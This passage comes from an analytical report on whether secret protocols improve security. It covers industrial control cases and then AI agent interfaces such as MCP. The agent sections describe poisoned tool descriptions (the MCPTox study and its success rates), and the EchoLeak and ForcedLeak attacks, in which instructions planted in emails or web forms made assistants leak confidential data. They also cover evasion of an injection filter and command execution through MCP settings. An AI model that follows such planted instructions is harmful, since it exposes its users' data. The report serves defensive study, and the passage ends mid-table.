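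The attackers seem to have learned TriStation from Schneider's own software. SecurityWeek's *Triton ICS Malware Developed Using Legitimate Code* reports that the security company FireEye found close similarities between the malware and a file in the program engineers use to set up the controllers. Reid Wightman of Dragos pointed out that anyone could buy this program online, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*. Schneider had never published the specification, but every customer received software that contained much of the same information.

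Secrecy may still have helped the refinery. FireEye's Steve Miller found typing mistakes in the attackers' version of the protocol and signs that they only partly understood it. SecurityWeek suggests that these gaps may have caused the problems that led to their discovery. With a full specification, the attackers might have made fewer mistakes. This is probably the best evidence for secrecy in the industrial record, though the refinery also depended on luck and on controllers that shut down safely when something went wrong.

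Secrecy hindered the defenders too. Netresec's *Reverse Engineering Proprietary ICS Protocols* explains that Wireshark, a program widely used to read network traffic, could not decode TriStation. Miller couldn't find a single recording of TriStation traffic and had to start from one message printed in an academic paper. Miller, Nozomi Networks and the German government's cybersecurity agency produced decoders and detection rules only after the attack. These tools might have helped the engineers who investigated the June shutdown, if they had thought to examine the network.

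People disagree about how difficult the attack was. Schneider's Andrew Kling told Dark Reading that it required "incredible resources", while Miller was surprised by how simple it was to imitate TriStation, which his team had come to understand in about six weeks. Both can be right, because besides working out the protocol, the attackers needed months inside the company's network and a previously unknown flaw in the controllers.

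TriStation's other weaknesses became public later. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, summarises a US government advisory about unencrypted data, hidden functions and poor access control in TriStation and a related communication module. Schneider released updates.

### Fifty-six flaws from ten vendors

TriStation was not unusual. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published 56 flaws in industrial products from ten vendors, under the name OT:ICEFALL ("OT" stands for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment). Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* gives a later total of 61 flaws from 13 vendors. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, describe how the researchers examined 45 product families:

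1. They chose products that were common in the networks of Forescout's customers, and read the manuals and regulatory reports.
2. They operated each device and recorded its traffic to work out the structure of the messages.
3. Where a protocol was proprietary, they took apart the vendor's software to see how it wrote and read those messages.
4. They checked whether the protocol verified who was sending, protected data from being read or altered, and could be used to put the device out of action.
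5. They listed dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its built-in software, and checked what protected each one.
6. A second person checked every finding, and vendors had a chance to dispute it.

Every product family had at least one flaw that Wetzels and colleagues considered trivial. Only 51% of the devices required any login before accepting new firmware, and some of those used the same password on every unit. Most (78%) did not check new firmware for the vendor's digital signature.

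The project also measured how much protection secrecy gives. Forescout reports that reverse-engineering one proprietary protocol took between one day and two person-weeks, while a complex system with several protocols took five to six person-months. At a cost of $200,000 a year per engineer, that is $800 to $8,000 for one protocol and up to $100,000 for a complex system. By comparison, Petro Rabigh lost more than $900,000 in ten days.

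In Anderson's model of open and closed systems, hiding the design makes every flaw several times harder to find. The industrial protocols suggest that an attacker instead pays once to learn the format and can then see immediately that nothing checks who sends a command. A cost of a few thousand dollars may discourage a vandal but won't stop a government, and one attacker can share the format with others.

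Forescout also argues that opacity makes risk harder to manage. Vendors often tell customers to protect the network around a device instead of the device itself. To do that well, customers have to know what an attacker could do. An attacker who can only change a target temperature may set off an alarm or run into a built-in limit, but one who can run their own program on the controller may be able to disable both. A customer who knows only that the protocol is "insecure" can't tell which to prepare for.

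Customers couldn't always rely on vendors for this information. Emerson decided that five of the reported problems were not vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them. Another vendor delayed publication for months because it had no fix ready. Wetzels and colleagues object that the flaw exists whether or not the vendor announces it. They are right, but an announcement can also inform attackers. When a flaw is this easy to find, customers probably gain more from an announcement than attackers do.

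Secrecy also hid how many vendors relied on the same component. Many build their controllers around ProConOS, which runs the customer's control program. When researchers found two flaws in ProConOS's protocols, the official records listed only its supplier, Phoenix Contact. Someone later reported one of the flaws again as if it were specific to a Yokogawa controller. Wetzels and colleagues list products from 13 vendors that may be at risk. A factory that bought from three of these vendors for variety could have had the same flaw in all its controllers without knowing it.

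Forescout sells products that monitor industrial networks, and it recommended them in the post announcing the flaws. Two of the academic paper's three authors worked there. But Forescout isn't the only source for the flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a list of 17 advisories covering products from nine of the vendors. The researchers also dropped or changed their findings in the few cases where a vendor convinced them to, though they published more than ten findings that vendors still disputed.

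CISA's advisories don't confirm that secrecy made the products worse. To show that, Forescout would have had to compare them with similar products that used published protocols, and the Modbus case suggests that many of those would have done just as badly.

Fabela raises a different objection, asking whether it helps to register engineering decisions as vulnerabilities when customers can't fix most of them. That is a fair question for a factory that can't act on the hundreds of new entries on its list, but a company choosing its next controller can use the same information to buy a safer one.

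### Why flawed products held security certificates

Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the product families had some form of security certificate. They give several reasons why certification missed such obvious flaws.

A certificate covers only the parts of a product that the vendor submits for testing, and these may not include the functions engineers use to program it. Many tests also check only that a feature exists. A tester might see a login screen and record that the product checks passwords. But in some products only the engineer's software checks the password, and the controller accepts commands from any program that skips this step.

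Secrecy makes protocols harder to test. Testers can send malformed messages to a device that uses an open protocol because they know what a correct message looks like. With a proprietary protocol, they first need to get the specification or take the time to work it out. Wetzels and colleagues therefore expect testers to leave proprietary protocols out more often. A certificate can then cover a device's web page, which uses a well-known protocol, but not the proprietary protocol that can stop its motor.

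The standards are also vaguely worded. The levels in the main family, IEC 62443, range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against government attackers, but the attackers are described in terms such as "moderate resources". Wetzels and colleagues point out that a capable teenager with free software and a few spare weeks could break many proprietary extensions of Modbus, and that the standard doesn't make clear which level such an attacker belongs to. When a product moves up a level, the requirements it has already passed also carry over, and auditors are unlikely to retest them more strictly.

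Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told SecurityWeek that certificates could create a false sense of security. The 74% figure supports this, since each of those certified families had a trivial flaw. But the study didn't report whether certified products had fewer or less serious flaws than the rest, so it doesn't show that certification is useless.

### A protected standard that owners set up badly

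OPC UA is a newer industrial protocol with a published specification. It supports encryption, logins and digital certificates, which let two machines confirm each other's identity, but owners can turn much of this off.

In 2020 Markus Dahlmanns and colleagues searched the internet for OPC UA servers and checked the security settings each one offered (*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*). They found problems on 92% of the servers. Access control was missing on 24%, security functions were switched off on 24%, and 25% used outdated cryptography. Several hundred devices on different networks shared a certificate, so someone who obtained one device's secret key could have impersonated the others.

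Servers that anyone can reach from the internet are probably less carefully managed than those behind a firewall, so 92% is likely too high for OPC UA as a whole. Still, the count shows that a protocol with good protections can be unsafe in practice if they are optional. It also shows an advantage of publishing the protocol, since Dahlmanns and colleagues knew the format and could ask any server about its settings. Owners could fix most of the problems without waiting for a new version.

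OPC UA hasn't replaced the vendors' own protocols. In *A Decade After Stuxnet* (Finck, 2023), the company ENLYZE explains that it had to work out proprietary protocols itself to collect data from its customers' machines. Finck attributes the incompatibility partly to vendors' interest in keeping customers, and says that a controller still typically uses a private protocol to communicate with an operator's screen from the same vendor. ENLYZE would benefit from more openness, but its experience shows that secrecy makes things harder for ordinary customers as well as for attackers.

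### Siemens's shared key

Siemens built cryptography into the proprietary protocol for its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which are among the most widely used in the world. In October 2022 the security company Claroty reported that it had extracted a secret key from one of these controllers. Siemens had put the same key in every controller of a product family, so an attacker who extracted it once could get past the protection on all the others in that family.

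Siemens had introduced this design in 2013. It explained that at the time there was no practical way to distribute and manage separate keys in industrial systems. Later versions gave each controller its own key, but customers had to update both the controllers and the software that programs them.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that owners can change their keys. If every device has the same key and customers can't change it, the key is in effect part of the design. Owners of OPC UA devices with shared certificates made a similar mistake, so publishing a protocol doesn't prevent the problem. But they could replace their certificates one at a time, while Siemens's customers had to wait for Siemens.

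### A radio cipher that stayed secret for decades

TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies, railways and energy companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard but kept its ciphers secret. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue, who had extracted the ciphers from a radio, announced five vulnerabilities.

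The most serious weakness was in a cipher called TEA1, which reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker can try them all much faster. The table assumes a computer that tests 100 million keys a second.

| Effective key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 380 million years |
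| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 23 years |
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 43 seconds |

Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and said that export regulations determine how strong such encryption may be. This may well be why the cipher was weak, but it doesn't explain why customers had to believe it was stronger. If the cipher had been published, any specialist who read it would have noticed the reduction to 32 bits. ETSI later decided to publish the ciphers.

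Some TETRA users add a second layer, end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one radio to another. The 2023 advice was that this layer would reduce the danger from TEA1. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that the second layer also had flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). The design was proprietary, and one version cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. 1,000 computers could try every 56-bit key in about eight days, by the calculation in the table.

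The Stack counts six new vulnerabilities, four of them rated critical, including one that lets an attacker insert false voice messages without knowing the key. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that the users who rely on this layer are typically the most sensitive ones. They had followed sensible advice, but neither they nor most of the people who gave it could examine the layer.

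Repairs are again uneven. A reader's comment on *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Midnight Blue on flaws in Sepura radios. Two were due for a fix, but Sepura considered another a design decision and did not intend to change it.

No outsider publicly broke TETRA's ciphers for more than 20 years, and secrecy may have kept ordinary criminals from listening in. But a government with a good laboratory could have extracted the ciphers at any time and had no reason to announce it. The lack of published breaks is therefore poor evidence that the system was secure.

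### The false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

On 5 April 2026 a false emergency signal sent over TETRA radio stopped four trains on Taiwan's high-speed railway. Prosecutors indicted a 23-year-old university student over the signal on 7 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026).

*男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026) gives the prosecutors' account of how a university student broke into a high-speed railway's radio system. A friend supplied a radio and the railway's network settings. The student guessed the identity number of an individual radio and sent an alarm, which the control centre's computer automatically forwarded to drivers nearby. Three passenger trains and one empty train braked, and the delays totalled 48 minutes. Prosecutors believe the student acted out of curiosity and have asked for a two-year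 sentence.

The network accepted a radio because it had the right settings, which the friend had been able to pass on. Early reports treated this as another failure of TETRA's encryption, but the indictment, as 張 describes it, doesn't mention a broken cipher. Domino Theory adds that the railway had reportedly not changed its encryption keys in 19 years, which would mean since it opened. If so, the railway had not used the main advantage of keys, which is that an owner can replace them.

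SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* reports that Taiwan's railway regulator told the high-speed rail operator to monitor its radio traffic, update its identity codes and manage its equipment better. The operator has since added checks on each radio's identity and on radios that register from an unexpected place. The repair didn't require a new radio standard, so in this respect the case is closer to the badly configured OPC UA servers than to the weak cipher.

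### What the comparison can and can't separate

When a protocol had no protection, secrecy added days, weeks or sometimes months to an attacker's work. The Lviv attackers had a public specification, and the Triton attackers had to study Schneider's software, but both could send commands to a controller once they reached it. Checking the sender's identity would have made a bigger difference than hiding the format.

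Among the protocols that had security protections, the main difference was who could discover and repair a failure. Outsiders could count insecure OPC UA settings across the internet, and owners could correct them. With Siemens's controllers and TETRA's ciphers, a specialist first had to extract the secret, and only the vendor or the standards body could change the design. Two or three cases on each side are too few to show that this difference always holds.

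Age is one of several other factors that make it hard to blame secrecy or credit openness. Engineers designed Modbus in the 1970s and OPC UA in the 2000s, when they already knew that industrial networks would connect to the internet. Both have public specifications, so most of the difference in protection is probably due to the 30 years between them.

A controller's security also depends on its isolation from the internet. An unprotected controller behind a good firewall may never have a problem, while a better-protected one on the open internet may fail within days. A vendor can easily mistake protection from a customer's firewall for a benefit of a secret protocol.

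The argument for openness is weaker when equipment is replaced slowly, because publishing a flaw helps only if somebody can then fix it. A refinery can't replace its safety system as easily as people update a phone app. Project Basecamp set out in 2012 to make the weaknesses of controllers so obvious that owners would demand better ones. Wetzels and colleagues note that the project covered only five models, but they still found insecure designs throughout the industry a decade later. Schneider released a safer version of the Triconex controller in June 2018, and in March 2022 the FBI warned that older ones were still in use.

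Forescout's closing findings point to another obstacle, which is that vendors often release incomplete fixes that lead to new vulnerabilities.

The record also depends on where researchers chose to look, and very few people do this work. Jos Wetzels worked on both OT:ICEFALL and the TETRA research. If he had spent those years on something else, two of the best-known cases against secrecy might be missing from the record, and the products would have been no safer. Published protocols are easier to study, so their flaws are more likely to be on record. Counting known flaws would therefore make secret protocols look more secure than they are.

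### Which features carry over to agent interfaces

| Feature of the industrial cases | Does it apply to agent interfaces? |
|---|---|
| Attackers can obtain the vendor's software and study it | Yes, for host programs that customers install; much less for agents that run on the vendor's servers |
| The receiver doesn't know who sent a command | Partly. The program name in an MCP request is unverified, but a server can require credentials |
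| Protections are optional | Yes. A host program can conform to MCP without asking the user to approve calls |
| One component appears under many brands | Yes. Closed products can contain the same open libraries without saying so |
| Testers leave out what they can't read | Probably, if buyers begin to rely on certificates for agents |
| Equipment stays in use for decades | Mostly no. Vendors can update software quickly, though some customers will delay |
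| Designers expected an isolated network | No. Many agents read websites and emails from strangers as part of their normal work |
| A command has one fixed meaning | No. The text that a tool returns can change what the model does next |

A vendor that discovers a shared key or a missing check in a hosted agent product may be able to fix it for every customer in a day, whereas Siemens's customers had to update their controllers plant by plant. Keeping an interface secret is therefore less dangerous for agents than for industrial controllers, provided the vendor finds out about the flaw.

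The last row of the table shows why secrecy would protect agents less than it protects industrial controllers. Someone who wants a controller to open a valve has to learn its protocol or obtain software that uses it. But an attacker who plants instructions for an agent in an email can write them in plain English, because the agent's model and host program will turn them into correctly formatted calls. The attacker would not need even the few days that Forescout's researchers spent working on a secret protocol.

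## What the security record of agent protocols shows

MCP is two years old, and researchers have already published hundreds of flaws in software that uses it. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports that one study verified 253 of them across 118 MCP servers.

Confirmed attacks are harder to find. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added the first one involving MCP on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). The flaw was in LiteLLM, an open source gateway between applications and AI models. When one of its login checks failed, LiteLLM let the caller through.

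### A design choice that Anthropic declined to change

An MCP server can run on the same computer as the host program. In that case the host program starts the server by running a command stored in its settings, and the two exchange messages over a local connection called STDIO. In April 2026 the security company OX Security objected that MCP's official libraries run whatever command the settings contain. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the host program receives an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run programs on that computer.

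OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several products that let outsiders run commands. Some tools for building AI applications had web pages where a visitor could enter a command, sometimes without logging in. In several code editors, planted instructions could lead the agent to change its own settings, and in Windsurf this required no action from the user. OX ran commands on six live platforms. It also submitted a harmless test package to 11 registries of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

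OX put the reach of the problem at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. It extrapolated the second figure from about 7,000 servers it found on public addresses with STDIO switched on, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. This implies that only one instance in 29 is public, but the share of servers that companies keep on private networks is very hard to measure. An attacker also needs some way to change the settings, which many of the 200,000 may not offer. The figure is best read as a rough upper limit on how many systems have the design, not as a count of systems that attackers could enter.

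Anthropic declined to change the protocol. OX says the company considers the behaviour a secure default and leaves developers to check what goes into the settings. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". It says the best case for Anthropic's position is that STDIO exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the settings already has authority to run programs on that machine. On this argument, restricting the commands would either break the connection or move the danger into the program it starts. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, partly agrees. He told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol.

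OX answers that thousands of developers will not all check their input correctly. It wants the official libraries to run only commands that are on an approved list or declared in advance in a manifest. But OX bypassed the approved lists in two products, Flowise and Upsonic, which weakens the case for lists. A manifest would probably be stronger, but developers would have to prepare one for every local server.

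Anthropic's argument works well for a programmer who sets up their own computer, but badly for a web product in which a stranger can fill in the settings, and OX did the most damage in products of that kind. Curran also points out that, because of Anthropic's decision, the repair has to happen in thousands of places and unsafe configurations will last for years.

The early record supports him. OX's April list has ten products with high or critical flaws. Three had fixes, one had a warning, and the other six are marked only as "reported". Langflow, a tool for building agents that IBM maintains, had a partial fix in May, but its automatic login still gave outsiders a way in. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that IBM announced a critical flaw in the same automatic login on 28 October, and that earlier fixes had reduced the flaw but not removed it.

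Openness clearly sped up the discovery. OX started with one open source project, GPT Researcher, traced the behaviour to MCP's public libraries, and could then look for it in other projects. But an open licence doesn't oblige anyone to repair a library. Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation a month before OX first contacted Anthropic in January 2026, yet OX still had nobody else to ask for a fix. Nine days after that contact, Anthropic added a note to its security guidance advising caution with STDIO. Commercial vendors weren't always more responsive; OX says that Windsurf's security team never answered.

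### The same coding error in five organisations

MCP servers often fetch web pages or files for an agent. If a server doesn't check the address it receives, anyone steering the agent can make the server send requests to internal systems that they couldn't reach themselves. This vulnerability, called server-side request forgery, was common in web software long before MCP.

In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. By October five organisations had fixed it after he reported it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. According to Mohiuddin, five American federal servers still had unresolved findings, including one that handles veterans' claims (Stanciuc, 2026,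 *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*).

Google published an advisory that rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. The evidence for the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes is his own account. The JPMorgan case is the most instructive, because the bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version had two tools that fetched content, only one of which checked each address against an approved list. Both versions are open source, so an outsider could compare them and see where the mistake was introduced.

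Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but he chose where to look, so the five cases don't show how common the flaw is. The security company BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a similar exposure in 36.7% of them. CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers and isn't a rate for the whole industry.

Akamai, which runs networks and sells security services, examined three popular servers that connect agents to databases and found other old mistakes: unchecked database queries, missing logins and data that anyone could read. None of these errors depends on MCP's message format, and a programmer in a hurry could make all of them with a proprietary interface. Splitting the market among several protocols would therefore do little to prevent them, because programmers working separately can make the same errors, as students did in Knight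 and Leveson's experiment.

Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), puts part of the blame on the standard. He writes in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that MCP's specification doesn't define binding security requirements. This is an overstatement, because the specification's login rules contain many binding requirements. But nobody inspects a server before it goes online, so in practice a binding rule can have much the same effect as a recommendation.

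### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker who offers a tool can hide instructions in its description. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, ran the first large test of this attack:

1. They collected the descriptions of 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers.
2. For each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned tool. Its description told the agent to misuse one of the legitimate tools.
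3. They gave the model an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email.
4. They recorded which tool the model asked to call, and with what details. The attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted.

The attack works without the agent ever running the poisoned tool, so a host program that only restricts new or untrusted tools would miss it. Across 20 models and settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

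The most successful attacks, which worked in 46.7% of cases, tried to change a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that tried to make the agent do something unrelated worked in 27% to 37% of cases. This is a problem for safeguards that require the user to approve each call, because the user would see the expected tool and could catch the attack only by noticing the wrong address.

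Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their figures for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, support half of this:

| Model | Attack success with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
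| Qwen3-235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning made every model tested much easier to fool. Model size had no consistent effect on safety. The 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the smaller one, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion-parameter model.

The test covered only the model's requests, and a host program with good safeguards might have blocked some of them before they were carried out. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents people use now. Later work has examined the software around the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes four increasingly sophisticated poisoning attacks designed to test the defences of host programs. In the *HarnessRisk* experiment, which used newer models, instructions hidden in files and messages still succeeded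 in about 44% of runs on average. The two rates aren't comparable because the attacks were different, but the underlying weakness plainly remained.

Controlling which servers may connect would protect against poisoned descriptions better than keeping the format secret. To poison a description, an attacker must first get their server connected to the victim's agent. The nine registries that accepted OX's package made that easy, whereas OpenAI reviewed all its old ChatGPT Plugins. An operator using MCP can likewise admit only servers it has checked, although a server's owner may change a description after the review.

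### How MCP's login rules changed

When an agent uses a remote server on someone's behalf, the server has to identify that person's account. MCP uses OAuth for this, a common system in which the user logs in with a service and approves limited access. The service then issues a token, a temporary pass that the agent's software presents with each call. Every major version of MCP has tightened the rules for this process.

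| Version | Change | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login required for remote servers | None |
| March 2025 | Servers that use OAuth must follow its newer, stricter form | Thieves who intercept a login and complete it themselves |
| June 2025 | Each token is for one named server, and servers must check this | A malicious server that reuses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client programs should preferably identify themselves through a published document instead of registering on the spot | Strangers who register under a false name |
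| July 2026 | Client programs must tie their credentials to the login service that issued them | A malicious server that redirects credentials to a fake login service |

The history up to November 2025 comes mainly from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The project's own change lists confirm the June 2025 requirement and the July 2026 rules. Model Context Protocol (2025) gives malicious servers as the reason for the June requirement. The Agentic AI Foundation says the latest changes make it less likely that software will accept a login from the wrong source. A client program must check the name of the login service if the service supplies it, but a gap remains because Model Context Protocol (2026) only recommends that services do so.

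These rules govern how a login works, not whether a server has one. A server can still offer its tools to anybody.

Even the official libraries fell behind the specification. On 20 October 2026, the project published five advisories about its TypeScript library, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service, which the June 2025 rule was meant to prevent. Sixteen months after that rule, developers who installed the fixed version still had to turn on the check themselves. Two of the other four flaws also required developers to change their own code.

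The Python library had a similar flaw. Client programs built with it didn't always check which login service a server sent them to, so a malicious server could collect their credentials. The security firm Cycode reported the flaw, and the fix came out on 7 September, six weeks after the July rules. Two of the login methods, both for programs that run unattended, remain vulnerable after the fix is installed until the developer also names the correct login service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that Python hides the warning about this by default in one of the fixed versions.

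The maintainers presumably left these checks off because turning them on would have broken working programs. This is a disadvantage of a widely used standard, whereas a firm that controls every program on its interface could update them all at once.

Zhou and colleagues provide the best measurement of how many servers kept up. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, and contacted each one. Of the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, 29% used a fixed password or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal sales system.

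Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. These results don't show that every OAuth server is flawed, because the test only worked on servers that let a new program register itself automatically, and the researchers left out 316 that sat behind strict company controls. Automatic registration was also the biggest source of problems, with flaws on 96.6% of the servers tested. It had already become a fallback in MCP in November 2025. The researchers suggest that the rapid changes to the rules may help explain why so many servers don't meet them.

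In a smaller survey, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 servers listed in two public registries in June 2025. Only seven (9%) were open to anyone, while 63 required a login. This share is much lower than Zhou's 40%, probably because Zhou used a search engine, which also finds forgotten test servers that nobody would list in a registry.

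In Sohail's survey, 95% of the servers hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform that handles logins for its customers, required a login, compared with half of those hosted elsewhere. Careful operators may be more likely to choose Smithery, which may explain part of the gap, but none of its servers was open. A few hosting companies can apparently improve security faster than a specification can, even when the protocol is open. But outsiders can't read the tool descriptions behind the login, so they can't check them for poisoning.

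Both surveys predate the July 2026 version of the MCP rules, which also created new ways for developers to make mistakes. MCP no longer has sessions, so the host program holds a short text label that identifies the work in progress and sends it back with later requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who obtains this label may be able to use it unless the server checks on every request that it belongs to the caller. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), researchers at Akamai had raised the same concern before the release, though they also credit the new version with removing several older risks.

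### Flaws in proprietary agent products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. In June 2025 the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack that needed only one email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could read the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

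That September, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could put instructions in an enquiry submitted through the web form that companies use to hear from potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could send sales data to a web address that Salesforce still trusted, even though its registration had lapsed and Noma was able to buy it for $5.

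| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Aim Labs | Noma Security |
| Reported to the vendor | January 2025 | 28 July 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025, after about five months | 8 September 2025, after six weeks |
| Made public | June 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| What the public learned | How the attack worked, and Microsoft's statement that it had affected no customers | How the attack worked, and that Salesforce now limits where its agents can send data |

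Browser agents have flaws as well, and one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, came to light in July 2026.

Secrecy did little to protect Copilot or Agentforce. The researchers could write to the agent in ordinary language and watch what it did, so they didn't need the source code or the internal message format. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions without seeing how it worked.

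Central control was more useful. Microsoft and Salesforce protected every customer at once by changing their own servers, whereas only three of the ten products on OX's list had fixes when OX published it. But five months is a long time to leave open an attack that takes one email, and customers couldn't protect themselves in the meantime because they didn't know about it. They also have to take Microsoft's word that nobody used the attack, since only Microsoft has the complete records.

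Comparing these cases with MCP's isn't entirely fair to either side, because Microsoft and Salesforce each repaired one product, whereas OX was asking for a change to a component used in hundreds of them. Google's database server is a closer match, since it uses an open protocol but has a single owner, and Google fixed it. Whether a product has an owner willing to repair it seems to matter more than whether its interface is open.

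### Why flaw counts can't rank open against proprietary interfaces

MCP has far more published flaws than any proprietary agent interface, but this would probably be true even if MCP were more secure.

Counts of published flaws can make a less secure interface look safer. Suppose an open interface has 20 serious flaws, and researchers find and publish 10 of them. A proprietary interface has 40, but researchers find only 4, and the vendor publishes 2 of those. The public record would then list 10 flaws for the open interface and 2 for the proprietary one, although the proprietary one has twice as many.

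Each step in that example has some basis in the record. Anyone can download MCP's libraries and search them, increasingly with AI, while researchers who study Copilot have to work from outside. A flaw they find may never get a CVE number, the public identifier that security tools use to track flaws. Customers mainly use these numbers to learn what to update. If a vendor repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to update, so the vendor may see no need for a number. EchoLeak received one (CVE-2025-32711), but ForcedLeak apparently did not. When a vendor's own staff find and fix a flaw, outsiders may never hear of it.

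The official record of security flaws may be very incomplete, even for servers that use an open protocol. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 flaws in such servers but obtained only nine CVE numbers, so someone who relied on that record would have missed at least 97% of the flaws.

Flaws in open code can lack identifying numbers too. The Python library's login flaw still had none on 29 September, three weeks after the fix. Barnes (2026) reported in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that two flaws in packages for Laravel, a popular framework for building websites, also had no numbers, and warned that security scanners might overlook them.

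It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. The ten entries on OX's list all stem from the same design choice, and two of the products share a CVE number, so the total could be one, nine or ten. EchoLeak, by contrast, combined several weaknesses under a single CVE number.

MCP also has far more developers using it than any private interface does, so more researchers study it and more beginners write code for it. A private interface between one vendor's agent and a dozen of its own tools has fewer places for a mistake. Comparing flaws per user would help, but vendors rarely publish how many agents use a private interface, and download figures are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

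### What a fair comparison would need

The most direct test would connect the same model to the same ten tools twice, once through MCP and once through a proprietary interface. The same testers would attack both setups, with equal time, equal spending on AI tools and the source code of both. Repeating the test with new testers who don't have the code would show how much secrecy slows an attacker.

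Using two separate teams would also make it possible to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. If each team finds 20 flaws in an interface and 10 of them are the same, each has found half of the flaws the other found. If each has also found about half of all the flaws, the interface has about 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 of these between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, but the error would affect both interfaces.

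Laboratory tests can't show how quickly flaws in real products get fixed. Measuring this would require vendors and open source projects to publish every serious flaw they fix, including those their own staff find, along with the dates when they learned of it, when they released a fix, and when most users had the fix. Most users of a hosted product might have a fix within hours of its release. A fix to MCP's libraries could take months to reach most users, and if it also requires developers to change their own code, the maintainers may never know when most users are protected.

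The comparison would also need figures on harm. A flaw in a demonstration server with no real data matters much less than one in a bank's system, but each adds one to a count of flaws. Confirmed attacks per million agents, with an estimate of what each attack cost, would be more informative. These figures would be comparable only if both kinds of vendor looked equally hard for attacks, because a company that keeps poor records will find few.

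## What overseers can see through each kind of interface

Finding an attack, or an agent's ordinary mistake, depends on the records the agent's software keeps. Four kinds of overseer may want to read them. The user's organisation runs the agent and is accountable for its work. The model vendor looks for misuse and for faults in its model. An outside auditor checks the claims that the organisation and the vendor make, and a regulator checks whether they obey the law.

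All four need to know which action the agent took, what data it used, on whose authority it acted, and whether anyone could have altered the record afterwards. But they start with very different access:

| Overseer | A typical question | What it can read without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|
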